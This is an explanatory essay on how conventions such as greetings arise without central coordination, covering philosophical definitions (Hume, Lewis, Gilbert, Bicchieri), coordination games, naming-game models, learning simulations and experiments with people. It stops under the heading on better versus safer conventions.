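# Shaking hands or bumping elbows: how groups converge on shared norms without central coordination

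## What is a convention, and how does it differ from a rule or a shared goal?

When two strangers meet, they may shake hands or bump elbows. Either greeting works if both people choose it, but not if one puts out a hand while the other lifts an elbow. In most places people know which greeting to expect, although nobody picked it for them. This is a *convention*, a pattern that people follow because they expect others to, even though another pattern would also have worked. Other common examples are language, money and which side of the road people drive on. Philosophers have analysed conventions since David Hume in the eighteenth century. Economists model how they arise, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study whether groups of artificial agents also arrive at them.

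### The greeting as a game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The strangers, Ana and Tom, each get 1 point if their greetings match and 0 if they do not. In each cell below, Ana's points come first.

| | Tom offers a hand | Tom offers an elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Ana offers a hand | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana offers an elbow | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tom and Ana each get a payoff of 1 if both offer a hand or both offer an elbow, and 0 if they don't match. This is a *coordination game*, in which each person does best by matching the other, and there is more than one way to match.

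An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a pattern of behaviour in which no one would gain by being the only one to change. Shaking hands is an equilibrium because if either Ana or Tom alone switched to an elbow, that person's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Bumping elbows is an equilibrium for the same reason. It is not an equilibrium when one offers a hand and the other an elbow, since either person would gain by switching.

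Matching on hands and matching on elbows earn the same points, so each person's better choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Suppose Ana thinks that Tom will offer a hand with probability *p*. A hand then earns her *p* points on average and an elbow earns her 1 − *p*, so she should offer a hand if *p* is above one half and an elbow if it is below. Ana cannot work out *p* by reasoning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), which uses the same table for two friends choosing a restaurant, describes an attempt by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten to derive the choice of equilibrium from rationality. For this table, their theory has both people choose at random with even odds, so they match half the time and average half a point each. Strangers in the street usually do much better than that because they have learned from earlier greetings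 what to expect.

### Hume's rowers and Lewis's definition

Hume's example of a convention was two men rowing a boat. The boat moves only if they keep stroke together, which they do, according to Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, "by common convention for common interest, without any promise or contract". Each man pulls when he does because he expects the other to pull.

Hume was arguing against the view that government began with a contract. He thought that making promises and contracts itself depends on convention, so a contract could not have come first. Property grew up the way the rowers' stroke did. People leave one another's belongings alone once experience has given them, in Hume's words, quoted in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, "a confidence of the future regularity of their conduct". Bertrand Russell later made a similar point about language when he said it is hard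 to imagine elders who could not yet speak meeting to agree on the word for a cow.

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's idea into a definition, which is still arguably the standard one in philosophy, according to *Convention for One*, a short note on the subject. Take a population, a situation that keeps recurring in it (two people meet) and a regularity in what people do (they shake hands). The regularity is a convention for Lewis if:

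1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that all but at most one already do;
5. there is an alternative, incompatible with the existing regularity, that everyone would prefer all to follow if all but at most one already followed it.

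All of this must also be common knowledge in the population. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow for occasional exceptions.

Clauses 1 and 2 describe the habit and the expectation that sustains it, and clause 3 excludes serious conflicts of interest. Clause 4 requires more than equilibrium. In an equilibrium, Ana loses by departing; Lewis adds that she also wants Tom not to depart. That is true of greetings, where both people lose a point if one offers a hand and the other an elbow. It is not true of the practice that whoever already holds a thing keeps it and the other person backs off. Nobody gains by breaking this practice alone, but everyone would prefer that other people always backed off. The economist Robert Sugden counts it as a convention, and his version of the theory in effect drops clause 4. Greetings are conventions under either version.

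Clause 5 requires that an alternative exist. Everyone sleeps, but sleeping is not a convention, because people could not have settled on anything else. The philosopher Tyler Burge accepted the requirement but denied that people must know about the alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language, yet still speak it by convention. This correction seems fair, since a child who has never seen anyone bow can also greet by convention.

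Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's book contained the first full philosophical analysis of the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. To see why Lewis wanted it, suppose that Ana and Tom both know that people here shake hands, but Ana wrongly believes that Tom takes her for a visitor from a town where people bump elbows. She expects him to offer an elbow out of politeness, so she lifts hers while he holds out a hand. Both knew the custom, but Ana was wrong about what Tom believed about her. Still, infinitely many levels of knowledge are a lot to require for people to greet each other, and several critics have attacked this part of Lewis's definition. Even without it, his account keeps its core idea that people conform because they expect others to, and that they could have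 settled on something else.

### Gilbert's objection

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, raised a more serious difficulty in 1989. She argued that a circle of friends might have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though few of them still do it. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention, because it fails clause 1. Gilbert's larger complaint is that conventions seem to concern how people *should* behave as well as how they do behave. If people in some place stand a certain distance apart when they talk, it is natural to think that a newcomer ought to stand at that distance, but none of Lewis's five clauses contains an "ought".

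Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms that people ought to follow. Once a convention prevails, a person will realise that others expect and prefer them to conform. Conforming also gets that person what they want. Since people should do what suits both themselves and those around them, unless something else weighs against it, the person ought to conform. If they don't, others will see that they have acted against everyone's interest, including their own, and will tend to reproach or distrust them.

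Gilbert answered that a tendency is not enough, because rational people could in principle keep up a Lewisian convention without thinking that anyone ought to follow it and without enforcing it. She is right, but her point also gives a reason to use two terms, one for a pattern that rests on mutual expectation and another for a pattern that people also approve and enforce. By 2008 she was willing to grant that Lewis's account may handle some social phenomena well, while maintaining that hers handles many that he had overlooked.

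### Conventions and norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes conventions from norms by people's beliefs about others. An *empirical expectation* is the belief that enough people do something. A *normative expectation* is the belief that enough people think one ought to do it, and may sanction those who do not. (A *sanction* is any reaction that rewards or penalises conduct, from a smile or a frown to exclusion.) People follow a convention on condition that they hold the empirical expectation, and a norm on condition that they hold both.

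This explains the thank-you notes reasonably well. The guests believe that their hosts think they should write, but they can also see that hardly anyone does. Only one of the two expectations that support the norm remains, so most of them do not write. On this reading, Gilbert's example is a norm in decay rather than a counterexample to an account of conventions.

People who would act the same way whatever others did are not following a convention. Bicchieri points out that this is true of someone who wears a skullcap as part of a compact with God, even if everyone around him wears one.

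Bicchieri uses greetings to show why conventions need little policing. Strangers may bow, shake hands or put their palms together in front of the chest. Suppose everyone in a large population uses the same one and gets a payoff of 1. If one person deviates, her payoff drops to 0 and everyone else's drops to 1 − ε, where ε is too small to notice. The deviant bears nearly all the loss, so the others have no reason to punish her. Someone who doesn't pay his taxes, by contrast, gains while others bear the cost. Bicchieri argues that norms develop where individual and group interests conflict in this way.

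Her greeting example is less clear-cut than the payoffs suggest, because she also remarks that someone who deviates may seem uncouth, and being thought uncouth is already a mild sanction. For mixed cases, she proposes looking at a person's reason for conforming. Tom is following a convention if he would offer his hand even if nobody would frown at him for not doing so, simply because he wants the greeting to succeed, but he is following a norm if he does it only to avoid the frown. Plenty of people presumably shake hands for both reasons, which makes the handshake both a convention and a norm.

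In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on how machines and people might cooperate, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish conventions from norms by the type of game. They tie conventions to games of common interest, where everyone wants the same outcome, and norms to mixed-motive games, where interests partly conflict and social rewards and sanctions reinforce the pattern. This usually classifies cases the same way as Bicchieri's distinction, since people rarely need pressure to do what already suits them. The two distinctions differ when someone refuses an outstretched hand and everyone takes the refusal as an insult. The game is still one of common interest, but the bystanders react as they would to a broken norm.

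### Without a common objective

Ana and Tom have a common interest in matching each other's greeting for the few seconds in which they meet. This does not mean that they, or anyone else, want the whole town to greet in the same way. Hume's example of the rowing boat does not show this difference, because the two rowers are the entire population, so matching one's partner is the same as agreeing as a group.

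People who form a convention each want only to match the partner in front of them. They don't need a *common objective*, which is a goal that all members of a group hold and are rewarded for jointly. Suppose ten people work on two floors of an office and never meet anyone from the other floor. Everyone downstairs shakes hands and everyone upstairs bumps elbows. If each person is paid for matching their partner, everyone earns the maximum, and nobody has a reason to mind that the office has no common greeting. If the ten were instead paid as a team, with a bonus only if they all used the same greeting, the same behaviour would earn nothing, and someone would have a reason to go and talk to the other floor. Without that bonus, the office might still end up with one greeting if the floors started to mix, but this would be a by-product of people trying to match their partners.

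Some philosophers include a shared goal in the definition of a convention. Seumas Miller defines a convention by a "collective end" that its participants share and can reach only together, as drivers who keep to the right share the end of avoiding collisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is hard to apply to money, since each person who uses it may care only about their own welfare. Burge adds that people are often confused about what their practices are for. Gilbert's theory is more demanding, because it requires the parties to a convention to be jointly committed to it and to see themselves as a "we", as two travelling companions do but two passengers who happen to share a seat do not. People who greet each other in the street seem much more like the passengers than the companions.

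A rule from an authority differs from a convention because the authority decides once for everybody, as when a government chooses which side of the road people drive on. Bicchieri describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule that the state lays down, specifying whom it applies to and the penalty for breaking it. Social norms are usually unspoken, and nobody can say when they began. Dafoe and colleagues draw a similar contrast between centralised institutions, where an authority can shape the rules, and decentralised ones, which emerge from their members' interactions.

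A practice can be both a rule and a convention. Once everyone drives on the right, a driver has an excellent reason to keep right even when no police are around. A greeting differs from a traffic law in how it arose and who can change it. A parliament can move traffic to the other side of the road on a chosen morning, but it would struggle to change the handshake that way. A convention can also become a rule. Users of early file-sharing systems might refuse to share with people who shared nothing, and the designers could later build that refusal into the software.

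### Three tests

A group whose members all do the same thing does not necessarily have a convention. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) proposed three tests for telling the difference. They wanted a definition that works for animals, people and machines, so they look only at behaviour and assume nothing about what goes on inside the members' heads. They call whatever passes the tests a "norm", a term they use broadly enough to include conventions.

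- Regularity: does variation in the behaviour shrink across the group?
- Social maintenance: if the members lose the means to affect anything the others act as if they care about, does the regularity disappear? If it persists, did the same community maintain it earlier?
- Multiple equilibria: if many groups start out under similar conditions, do they settle on different patterns?

Animals in a dry landscape all drink at the only water source. This behavior is regular but not socially maintained, because each animal would go there even if the others took no notice. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding, meaning that the surroundings alone produce the uniformity. They also include agents that each learn the best response to a fixed environment on their own, since such agents may end up behaving identically without affecting one another.

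High-speed trading firms are harder to classify. They compete to react to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals, because the fastest firm takes the profit. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting it to 8.5. Social maintenance is present, because each firm's speed reduces the others' profits and no firm would pay for speed without competitors. But the case fails the multiple-equilibria test, because every market of this design develops a race towards whatever limit the technology allows. None settles on a slower pace, since the first firm to invest in speed would end the arrangement and the others have no way to punish it. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding, in which members influence one another but the structure of their interaction allows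 only one outcome. Changing that structure, for instance by trading in frequent batch auctions, ends the race.

Greetings pass the tests for a convention, although the evidence is better for some tests than for others. They are clearly regular. They are also socially maintained, since a mismatch spoils the moment for both people and each therefore has something at stake that the other can affect. Nobody is likely to run the removal test on the handshake. If mismatches suddenly had no consequences, people would probably keep shaking hands for a while out of habit, but that would not disqualify the handshake, because the community maintained it earlier.

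The usual evidence for multiple equilibria is that greetings differ between cultures. This is only suggestive, because cultures also differ in many other ways and the test is about groups under *similar* conditions. Sharecropping, in which a labourer farms a landowner's field for a share of the harvest, provides stronger evidence. In survey data from over 300 Indian villages, which Anagnou and Salge take from the economist H. Peyton Young, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages even where soil, rainfall and the size of holdings were alike. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why people share crops, but it does not determine the shares. The environment narrowed the options, and each village settled on one of those that remained. Similarly, an epidemic may make handshakes unwise but still leave people to settle on either the elbow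 bump or the bow.

The multiple-equilibria test is stricter than Lewis's fifth clause. Lewis requires only an alternative that people would want to keep following if they already did. Anagnou and Salge require that similar groups reach the alternative, so a stable one that no group reaches from a similar start does not count. They point to experiments with language models in which this happens. Other philosophers, including Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a pattern is to emerge and how likely it is to last once it has. On that view, the handshake is arbitrary to the extent that groups much like those that shake hands today could easily have ended up doing something else.

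## How do separate encounters add up to one convention?

Suppose a town has no settled greeting. People meet in pairs, and each knows only what happened in their own meetings. The *naming game* is a simple model in which such meetings still lead the whole group to the same choice. The AI researcher Luc Steels introduced it in the 1990s to study how robots and software agents could build a vocabulary without a designer. *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) examines a simplified version with three rules.

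### The naming game by hand

Every agent keeps a list of words for the same thing, and all the lists start empty. At each step, two agents chosen at random meet, one as the speaker and the other as the hearer.

1. The speaker says a random word from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a new word.
2. If the hearer has that word on its list, the meeting succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words.
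3. If the hearer does not have the word, the meeting fails, and the hearer adds it to its list.

No agent can see the group as a whole, and none gains anything from agreement in the group.

The words could equally be greetings. The table shows the lists of four agents, A, B, C and D, after each of six meetings, with two possible words, "shake" and "elbow". The last column gives the chance that "shake" will end up as the only word if every pair of agents is equally likely to meet next. That column starts at the second meeting because by then every agent has a word and nobody will invent another.

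| Meeting | A | B | C | D | Chance for "shake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A says "shake" to B | shake | shake | (empty) | (empty) | |
| 2. C says "elbow" to D | shake | shake | elbow | elbow | 50% |
| 3. B says "shake" to C | shake | shake | elbow, shake | elbow | 69% |
| 4. C says "shake" to A | shake | shake | shake | elbow | 83% |
| 5. A says "shake" to D | shake | shake | shake | elbow, shake | 97% |
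| 6. C says "shake" to D | shake | shake | shake | shake | 100% |

The first three meetings fail because the hearer does not know the word, but they spread the words. The fourth succeeds because C, who knows both words, happens to pick "shake", which A recognises. C then forgets "elbow". D learns "shake" in the fifth meeting and forgets "elbow" in the sixth.

C could just as easily have said "elbow" to A in the fourth meeting. A did not know that word and would have added it. B would then know only "shake", D would know only "elbow", and A and C would know both. Swapping the two words would give an equivalent situation, so each would have a 50% chance of winning. C's random pick determined whether "shake" had an 83% or a 50% chance of winning.

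Physicists call this *symmetry breaking*. The rules treat the two words alike, but the group cannot stay undecided forever, and small accidents eventually give one word a lead. That lead then tends to grow. The more agents know a word, the more often someone says it and the hearer recognises it, and each time that happens, both agents delete any other words from their lists.

For a large group with two words, Baronchelli and colleagues describe the process with equations. Let *s* be the share of agents who know only "shake", *e* the share who know only "elbow", and *b* the share who know both. Then *s* changes at the rate

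−*se* + *b*² + *sb*.

The first term covers agents who know only "shake" and hear "elbow", and so join the group that knows both. The second covers pairs who both know both words and succeed with "shake". The third is the net gain from meetings between an agent who knows only "shake" and one who knows both. The equation for *e* is the same with the words swapped. The shares stop changing if everyone says "shake", if everyone says "elbow", or at a balance where about 38% know only "shake", 38% only "elbow" and 24% both. (Baronchelli and colleagues print 0.18 for the first two shares, but that does not solve their equations.) This balance is unstable. The slightest excess of either word grows until everyone uses that word, and in simulations random fluctuations always create an excess.

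The same equations apply when two towns with different greetings merge. The larger town's greeting should win, even if that town is only slightly larger. In simulations, the smaller town's greeting sometimes wins by luck, but this happens less often when the combined population is larger. These results assume that everyone gives up a greeting equally easily, which isn't true if some people refuse to change.

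In the example, "shake" was also the first word invented, and early words are more likely to win. Across 100,000 simulated runs with 1,000 agents, a word's chance of winning fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every 150 meetings that passed before its invention. But a head start isn't necessary for agreement. When Baronchelli and colleagues gave every agent a different word at the outset, the group still settled on one.

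### How long agreement takes

The group always agrees in the end. At any point, one agent might by chance speak twice to each of the others and say the same word every time, after which everyone would hold only that word. Such a streak is very unlikely, but its probability is above zero and there are endless chances for it to happen, so the probability that the group never agrees is zero.

The group does not have to wait for such a streak. In simulations, the number of meetings before agreement grows roughly as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of agents. A group four times as large needs about eight times as many meetings, or twice as many per agent.

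A rough argument shows where the exponent comes from. Agents start out by inventing about *N*/2 different words. Suppose that each agent has come to know *k* of them. A hearer then recognises the speaker's word with a probability of about 2*k*/*N*. A failure adds one word to the lists, while a success deletes about 2*k* words, *k* from each agent. The lists stop growing when gains and losses balance:

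1 ≈ (2*k*/*N*) × 2*k*, so *k* ≈ √*N*/2.

At that point the *N* agents together hold a number of words proportional to *N*√*N*, or *N*^(3/2). Since a meeting adds only a word or two, the agents need on the order of *N*^(3/2) meetings to reach that total, and clearing the lists again takes about as long. In one run with 10,000 agents, the lists were longest after 620,000 meetings and everyone agreed after 1.3 million, or about 260 meetings per agent.

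Agents would notice little progress for most of that time. In a group of 10,000, only about one meeting in a hundred succeeds when the lists are longest. The success rate later rises sharply, and this rise takes up a smaller share of the whole process in larger groups.

Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, proved part of what the simulations had suggested. If each agent speaks at a constant rate, the time to agreement is at least about √*N*, and once only two words remain, the time left is at most proportional to log *N*. The exponent of 3/2 has since become a benchmark, and *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for groups of language models.

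The deletion rule makes agreement faster than plain copying would. In the Moran process, a standard model of simple copying, each individual needs a number of interactions proportional to *N*, rather than to √*N* as in the naming game, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017). For a group of 10,000, √*N* is only 100. The naming game is faster because each success also removes a word's competitors, while copying favors a word only in proportion to its popularity.

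### Learning from rewards

People might keep doing whatever has worked best for them so far, rather than forget every alternative after one success. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) studied a rule of this kind, *highest cumulative reward*, in *On the emergence of social conventions*. Two random agents meet, and each gets 1 point if their actions match and loses 1 point if they don't. An agent switches to the other action only if that action has earned it a higher total over a recent stretch of play.

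Suppose Ana first offers a hand and her partner lifts an elbow. Her total for hands is now −1. She has never tried an elbow, so its total is 0, and she switches. Her next two partners both offer hands, which brings her total for elbows down to −2, so she goes back to hands. If a mismatch scored 0 instead of −1, the total for hands could never fall below 0 and she would never try an elbow. In most of game theory, subtracting the same number from every payoff makes no difference, and Shoham and Tennenholtz admit that some readers may find its effect here jarring.

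They also banned rules that refer to particular actions or agents. Otherwise the designer could settle the matter with a rule like "always offer a hand." In their example, factory robots have to choose between two attachment parts, and either part works if all the robots use the same one. The parts came on the market after the designer had finished the robots, so the designer couldn't have named them in a rule.

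Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the group converges under these restrictions. With enough meetings, the probability that it has reached a convention gets arbitrarily close to certainty. The group then keeps the convention, since every later meeting rewards the common action. The theorem also covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. Even there, all the agents eventually cooperate, because they compare past totals instead of working out which action would work best against a given partner. In practice, cooperation took so long to emerge that Shoham and Tennenholtz called the rule useless for most purposes in that game.

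The rule works much better for coordination. They showed that no rule based only on an agent's own experience can guarantee a convention in fewer than about *n* log *n* meetings, where *n* is the number of agents. Everyone who starts with the losing action has to take part in at least one meeting before changing, and random pairing takes a long time to reach the last few. In simulations of the coordination game, their rule came close to this limit. The two-word naming game also needs on the order of *n* log *n* meetings.

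Groups sometimes converge more often when their members forget old encounters. Shoham and Tennenholtz ran 4,000 trials with 100 agents, in which each agent had 16 meetings on average. When agents remembered everything, more than 85% of them agreed in 3,010 of the trials. When agents cleared their memories each time they switched actions, that level of agreement occurred in 3,298. Old experiences can mislead an agent because its earlier partners may have switched actions since.

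In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau asked whether more general learning methods would also produce a convention. They use *social learning* to mean learning from encounters with ever-changing partners. Someone who always plays with the same partner can adapt to that partner's habits, but someone whose partner changes every time has to adapt to a whole crowd of people who are also adapting, so behaviour might not settle.

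*Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) describes experiments in which agents settled on one convention. The 225 agents, placed on a 15-by-15 grid, learned which side of the road to drive on. Each agent gained 4 points for a match and lost 1 for a mismatch. A norm counted as established once the average payoff reached 3.5, which means that nine in ten meetings matched. Agents that kept a running estimate of the payoff from each side (Q-learning) got there in about 100 rounds. Agents that gradually shifted their probabilities of choosing each side took about 1,000. Agents that counted how often others had chosen each side, and played the best reply to that record, needed about 50,000. Left and right won about equally often, as one would expect from symmetry breaking.

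Agents who met only their four nearest neighbours settled on a convention faster than those who could meet anyone. This surprised Mukherjee and colleagues, who had thought small neighbourhoods might each settle on their own side and delay wider agreement. They attribute the speed to repetition, because an agent with only four partners meets each of them often and sees few different behaviours.

### The naming game with people

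In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) ran the naming game online with groups of 24 people. In each round, every participant saw a picture of the same face and typed a name for it at the same time as a partner. If the names matched, both earned money, and if not, both lost some. They then saw each other's answer and moved on to another partner. Participants didn't know how many people were playing and weren't paid for reaching agreement across the whole group.

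The researchers compared three kinds of network. In the first, each player met only the four nearest players in a kind of row. In the second, each had four partners chosen at random from the group. In the third, any two players could meet.

The players in the row did well at first, and some groups matched half the time as early as round 4, but then they got stuck. After 25 rounds they still matched less than 75% of the time, and no name had ever spread to more than 45% of a group. Players with four random partners did no better. In both networks the most popular name reached a third of the players on average, because clusters of neighbours had settled on different names and kept them.

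When anyone could meet anyone, early success rates were lower because few players met the same partner twice. But the mixing also kept clusters from settling on their own names. One name passed 60% in every group by round 12, and everybody used it by rounds 20 to 22. Players who had never met could now match at the first attempt. Centola and Baronchelli repeated the experiment with 48 people because they thought more names and a smaller chance of meeting any given person might prevent agreement. All the freely mixing groups still reached a single name, but no other groups did.

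The experiment gives good evidence that people can form a group-wide convention without aiming for one. It is less clear why small neighbourhoods slowed people down but sped up the simulated drivers, though the number of options probably explains much of the difference. There are only two sides of the road, so two neighbouring clusters have an even chance of agreeing by accident. People can think of any number of names for a face, so nearly every cluster starts with its own.

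Time matters too. The simulated drivers had hundreds of rounds, and the players had 25. Foxall notes that the naming game always ends in agreement if the network is finite and connected, so the clusters would eventually merge in the model. Centola and Baronchelli therefore limit their conclusion to the time they could observe. Local clusters can last a long time outside the laboratory, though. Americans in different regions call the same kind of drink "soda", "pop" or "coke". *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, by Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, connects this with people's tendency to talk mostly to others nearby.

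### Is common knowledge needed?

David Lewis included common knowledge in his definition of convention, and he thought it lets people extend a habit from a few acquaintances to everyone else. Ana has met only a small part of the town, but she assumes that everyone there knows the custom and knows that the others know it, so she can greet a stranger with confidence. Participants in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment had no information about the group, but they may have guessed that one existed and reasoned about what its members would type.

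Simulated agents can make such guesses only if someone programs them to. In *Establishing conventional communication systems*, Barr (2004) built agents that he calls egocentric. Each has its own code, one of 24 possible ways to match four meanings to four signals. The speaker sends a signal, the hearer decodes it with its own code, and both find out whether their meanings matched. They then adjust their own codes. They ignore who their partner is, keep no record of what others believe, and have no concept of a community.

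In the first set of simulations, the agents used a small neural network to gradually strengthen links that worked and weaken those that failed. Each group converged on a single code. Groups of 100 took 92 rounds on average, and groups of 10,000 took only 178. By then, an agent in the larger groups could have met at most 2% of the others, so it shared a code with thousands of agents it had never met, without common knowledge.

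Barr also tried a cruder learning rule. After a failure, an agent may swap the meaning of the failed signal with that of its least reliable signal. The probability of a swap depends on how often the failed signal has failed within the agent's memory. In groups of 100, this rule worked best when agents considered only their current and last two meetings. With a memory of more than ten meetings, they never agreed before Barr stopped the runs, and groups of 1,000 or more did not agree at any memory length. Barr's explanation is that while everyone is still changing, a long record mostly describes habits that others have already dropped.

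Restricting whom the agents could meet helped here. In groups of 1,000, 85% of runs reached a single code when each agent dealt with about nine neighbours, but only 44% did when each had 27. The neural-network agents did better with more neighbours, so smaller neighbourhoods don't always help. Groups that failed to agree on one code still developed regional dialects, and adjacent dialects tended to resemble each other.

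Animal behaviour provides some support for Barr's view. *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which captive baboons, playing in changing pairs, saw two coloured squares and got a reward if both picked the same one. The whole population came to share a ranking of the seven colours used, although the baboons only ever played in pairs. Baboons seem unlikely to have endless layers of beliefs about one another's beliefs.

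Mohan and Biro gave the task to 40 pairs of people. Some pairs knew in advance that they had to match, and some could see each other's screens. The researchers had expected this extra information to help, but pairs that had it took longer to form a shared ranking of the colours. Copying weakens this as evidence against common knowledge, because a pair has less need for a ranking when one player can see the other's choice and copy it. In a second phase, 21 people from pairs that had formed a ranking played again, each with a newcomer to the task. These pairs formed a ranking faster, but it was not the one the experienced player had used before. The experienced players seem to have passed on only the knack of ranking the colours.

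Hawkins and colleagues object to drawing large conclusions from minimal agents. Models of how people interpret each other in conversation need much more elaborate reasoning than Barr's agents have, and it would be odd if people stopped using that reasoning whenever a convention was forming. They propose giving simple agents harder tasks, closer to those people face, and putting sophisticated agents into large networks to see what changes. Barr grants that a set of four signals is far simpler than a language, and that people know about their community's customs and can use that knowledge. He suggests that a sense of belonging to a community may result from noticing shared practices rather than come before them.

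Barr's simulations show that a convention can form without common knowledge, since his agents had none and still formed one. Lewis's definition of a convention requires common knowledge, so the agents' shared code would not qualify. But the code is arbitrary, and each agent does best to use it as long as the others do, so it seems more reasonable to drop the requirement than to find another word for the code. Common knowledge may still help people in ways these simulations leave out, for instance when a group wants to change a custom all at once.

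### Greetings in two steps

In most of these models, both people act at the same moment. But people often take turns when they greet each other, so Tom can see Ana's outstretched hand before he responds. Katoh, Hafızoğlu and colleagues simulated such greetings with 100 agents in *Emergence of Multi-Step Conventions*. One agent opens with one of two greetings, and the other sees it and replies. Both get 1 point if the greetings match and nothing otherwise. The replying agent always learns from its own rewards, but the researchers varied how agents choose an opening. They ran each method 50 times on each of five networks, for 2,000 rounds per run, and counted a run as successful if at least 90% of agents made the same choice in any round.

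| How agents choose their opening | Successful runs out of 250 |
|---|---|
| By their own past rewards | 0 |
| By copying how their last ten partners opened | 148 |
| By copying how their neighbours last opened | 250 |
| By an equal mix of all three | 1 |

Learning from rewards was enough for Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents and for the simulated drivers, but it never worked here. The agents quickly learned to copy whichever greeting their partner opened with, hand or elbow, so either opening earned 1 point. Each agent stuck with the opening it happened to prefer because it had no reason to change. In the naming game the hearer also goes second, but it cannot succeed by repeating the word, because it has to know the word already.

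When agents copied their neighbours, the group always settled on a common opening. It also did so when they copied past partners, given up to 10,000 rounds. As in the other simulations, a shorter memory was better. Agents that considered only their latest partner first reached 90% agreement after about 250 rounds on average, compared with about 1,700 for agents that remembered ten partners and 12,500 for those that remembered thirty.

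The agreement did not always last. Over a few thousand rounds, a group whose agents copied their neighbours could switch from one opening to the other and sometimes back. Agents occasionally chose at random, even if only once in a thousand times, and now and then such a choice spread through the whole group. Katoh and colleagues trace this to the copying rule. On average, exactly one agent copies each agent's choice, however popular that choice is, so the rule does not favour the majority's opening over a rare one. Switches became rarer when agents chose at random less often, and would have stopped only if agents never did so.

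The common opening is closer to a fashion than to a convention in Lewis's sense, because an agent that opens with an elbow in a group of handshakers loses nothing when its partner answers with an elbow. Larger groups took longer to reach a common opening, but not in proportion to their size. The average rose from about 280 rounds for 200 agents to about 590 for 700. The two greetings were equally good, and neither won much more often than the other in the 250 runs where agents copied their neighbours (112 against 138).

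## Which convention wins when several would work?

In most simulations of the naming game and related models, the options are equally good and chance determines which one wins. Real alternatives usually differ. One greeting may stand out more than another, offer greater benefits, or be safer for someone who doesn't know what to expect. People may also disagree about which one they like.

### Focal points

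The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City with no agreed place and no way to communicate. Most picked Grand Central station. Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect it to stand out to others.

What stands out depends on what people have in common. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* that Schelling's participants were all students at Yale. They would normally have taken the train from New Haven to Grand Central. People who usually arrive by plane might well have chosen somewhere else.

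A situation can also have more than one focal point. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, describes an experiment in which two players had to agree on how to divide a pile of chips or lose them all. When a chip was worth the same amount of money to both players, the great majority split the pile equally. When the chips were worth more to one player than to the other, and both knew it, they could split either the chips or the money equally, and they failed to agree much more often.

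Salience explains why people keep to a convention better than it explains how the convention began. Steering left stands out to drivers in England because they have all seen other people do it. In *Spontaneous order*, Collins quotes the question of how people came to steer left in the first place.

Suppose that Ana and Tom are paid 5 for matching on one convention, 2 for matching on another, and nothing for a mismatch. Nearly everyone would go for the 5, but this choice is hard to justify in classical game theory, as Coenen, Raafat and Chater (2011) explain in *Investigating Convention Shifts and Team Reasoning in Multi-Agent Simulations*. Ana should choose the better convention if Tom will, but Tom should choose it only if Ana will, and so on without end. One proposed solution is *team reasoning*, in which Ana works out what would be best for the two of them together and does her part. She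 then needs some confidence that Tom is reasoning the same way. If people instead go by what others have been doing, their choice depends on how many of those others already use the better convention.

### How many partners have to switch?

Suppose that matching on a handshake pays *a*, matching on an elbow bump pays *b*, and a mismatch pays 0. If a share *q* of Ana's partners use elbows, an elbow earns her *bq* on average and a hand earns her *a*(1 − *q*). The elbow is the better choice when

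*bq* > *a*(1 − *q*), which means *q* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If the two greetings have equal payoffs, the threshold is one half. If shaking has a payoff of 2 and bumping has a payoff of 1, Ana should switch from shaking to bumping only once more than two thirds of her partners bump. In a town of elbow bumpers, she should switch to shaking once more than one third of her partners shake. Anything that makes handshakes less attractive, such as an epidemic, lowers *a*, the payoff from shaking, and so lowers the threshold for switching to bumping.

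A greeting with greater benefits therefore needs fewer adopters before it takes over, but it does need some. The first person to shake hands in a town of elbow bumpers gains nothing, no matter how much better off everyone would be if they all shook hands.

The formula assumes that people know how common each greeting is and respond to that. Agents that consider only their own past payoffs can be less likely to switch. In simulations by Coenen and colleagues, the established convention had a payoff of 2 and the new one a payoff of 5, so the formula's threshold was two sevenths, or about 29%. But the group switched more than half the time only when almost as many agents started with the new convention as with the old one. Each agent chose whichever convention had the higher average payoff over its last three meetings, counting an untried convention as zero. An agent that had used only the old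 convention therefore had no reason to try the new one until the old one had failed three times in a row. Agents that started with the new convention kept meeting partners who didn't use it, and many of them gave it up.

### The better convention and the safer one

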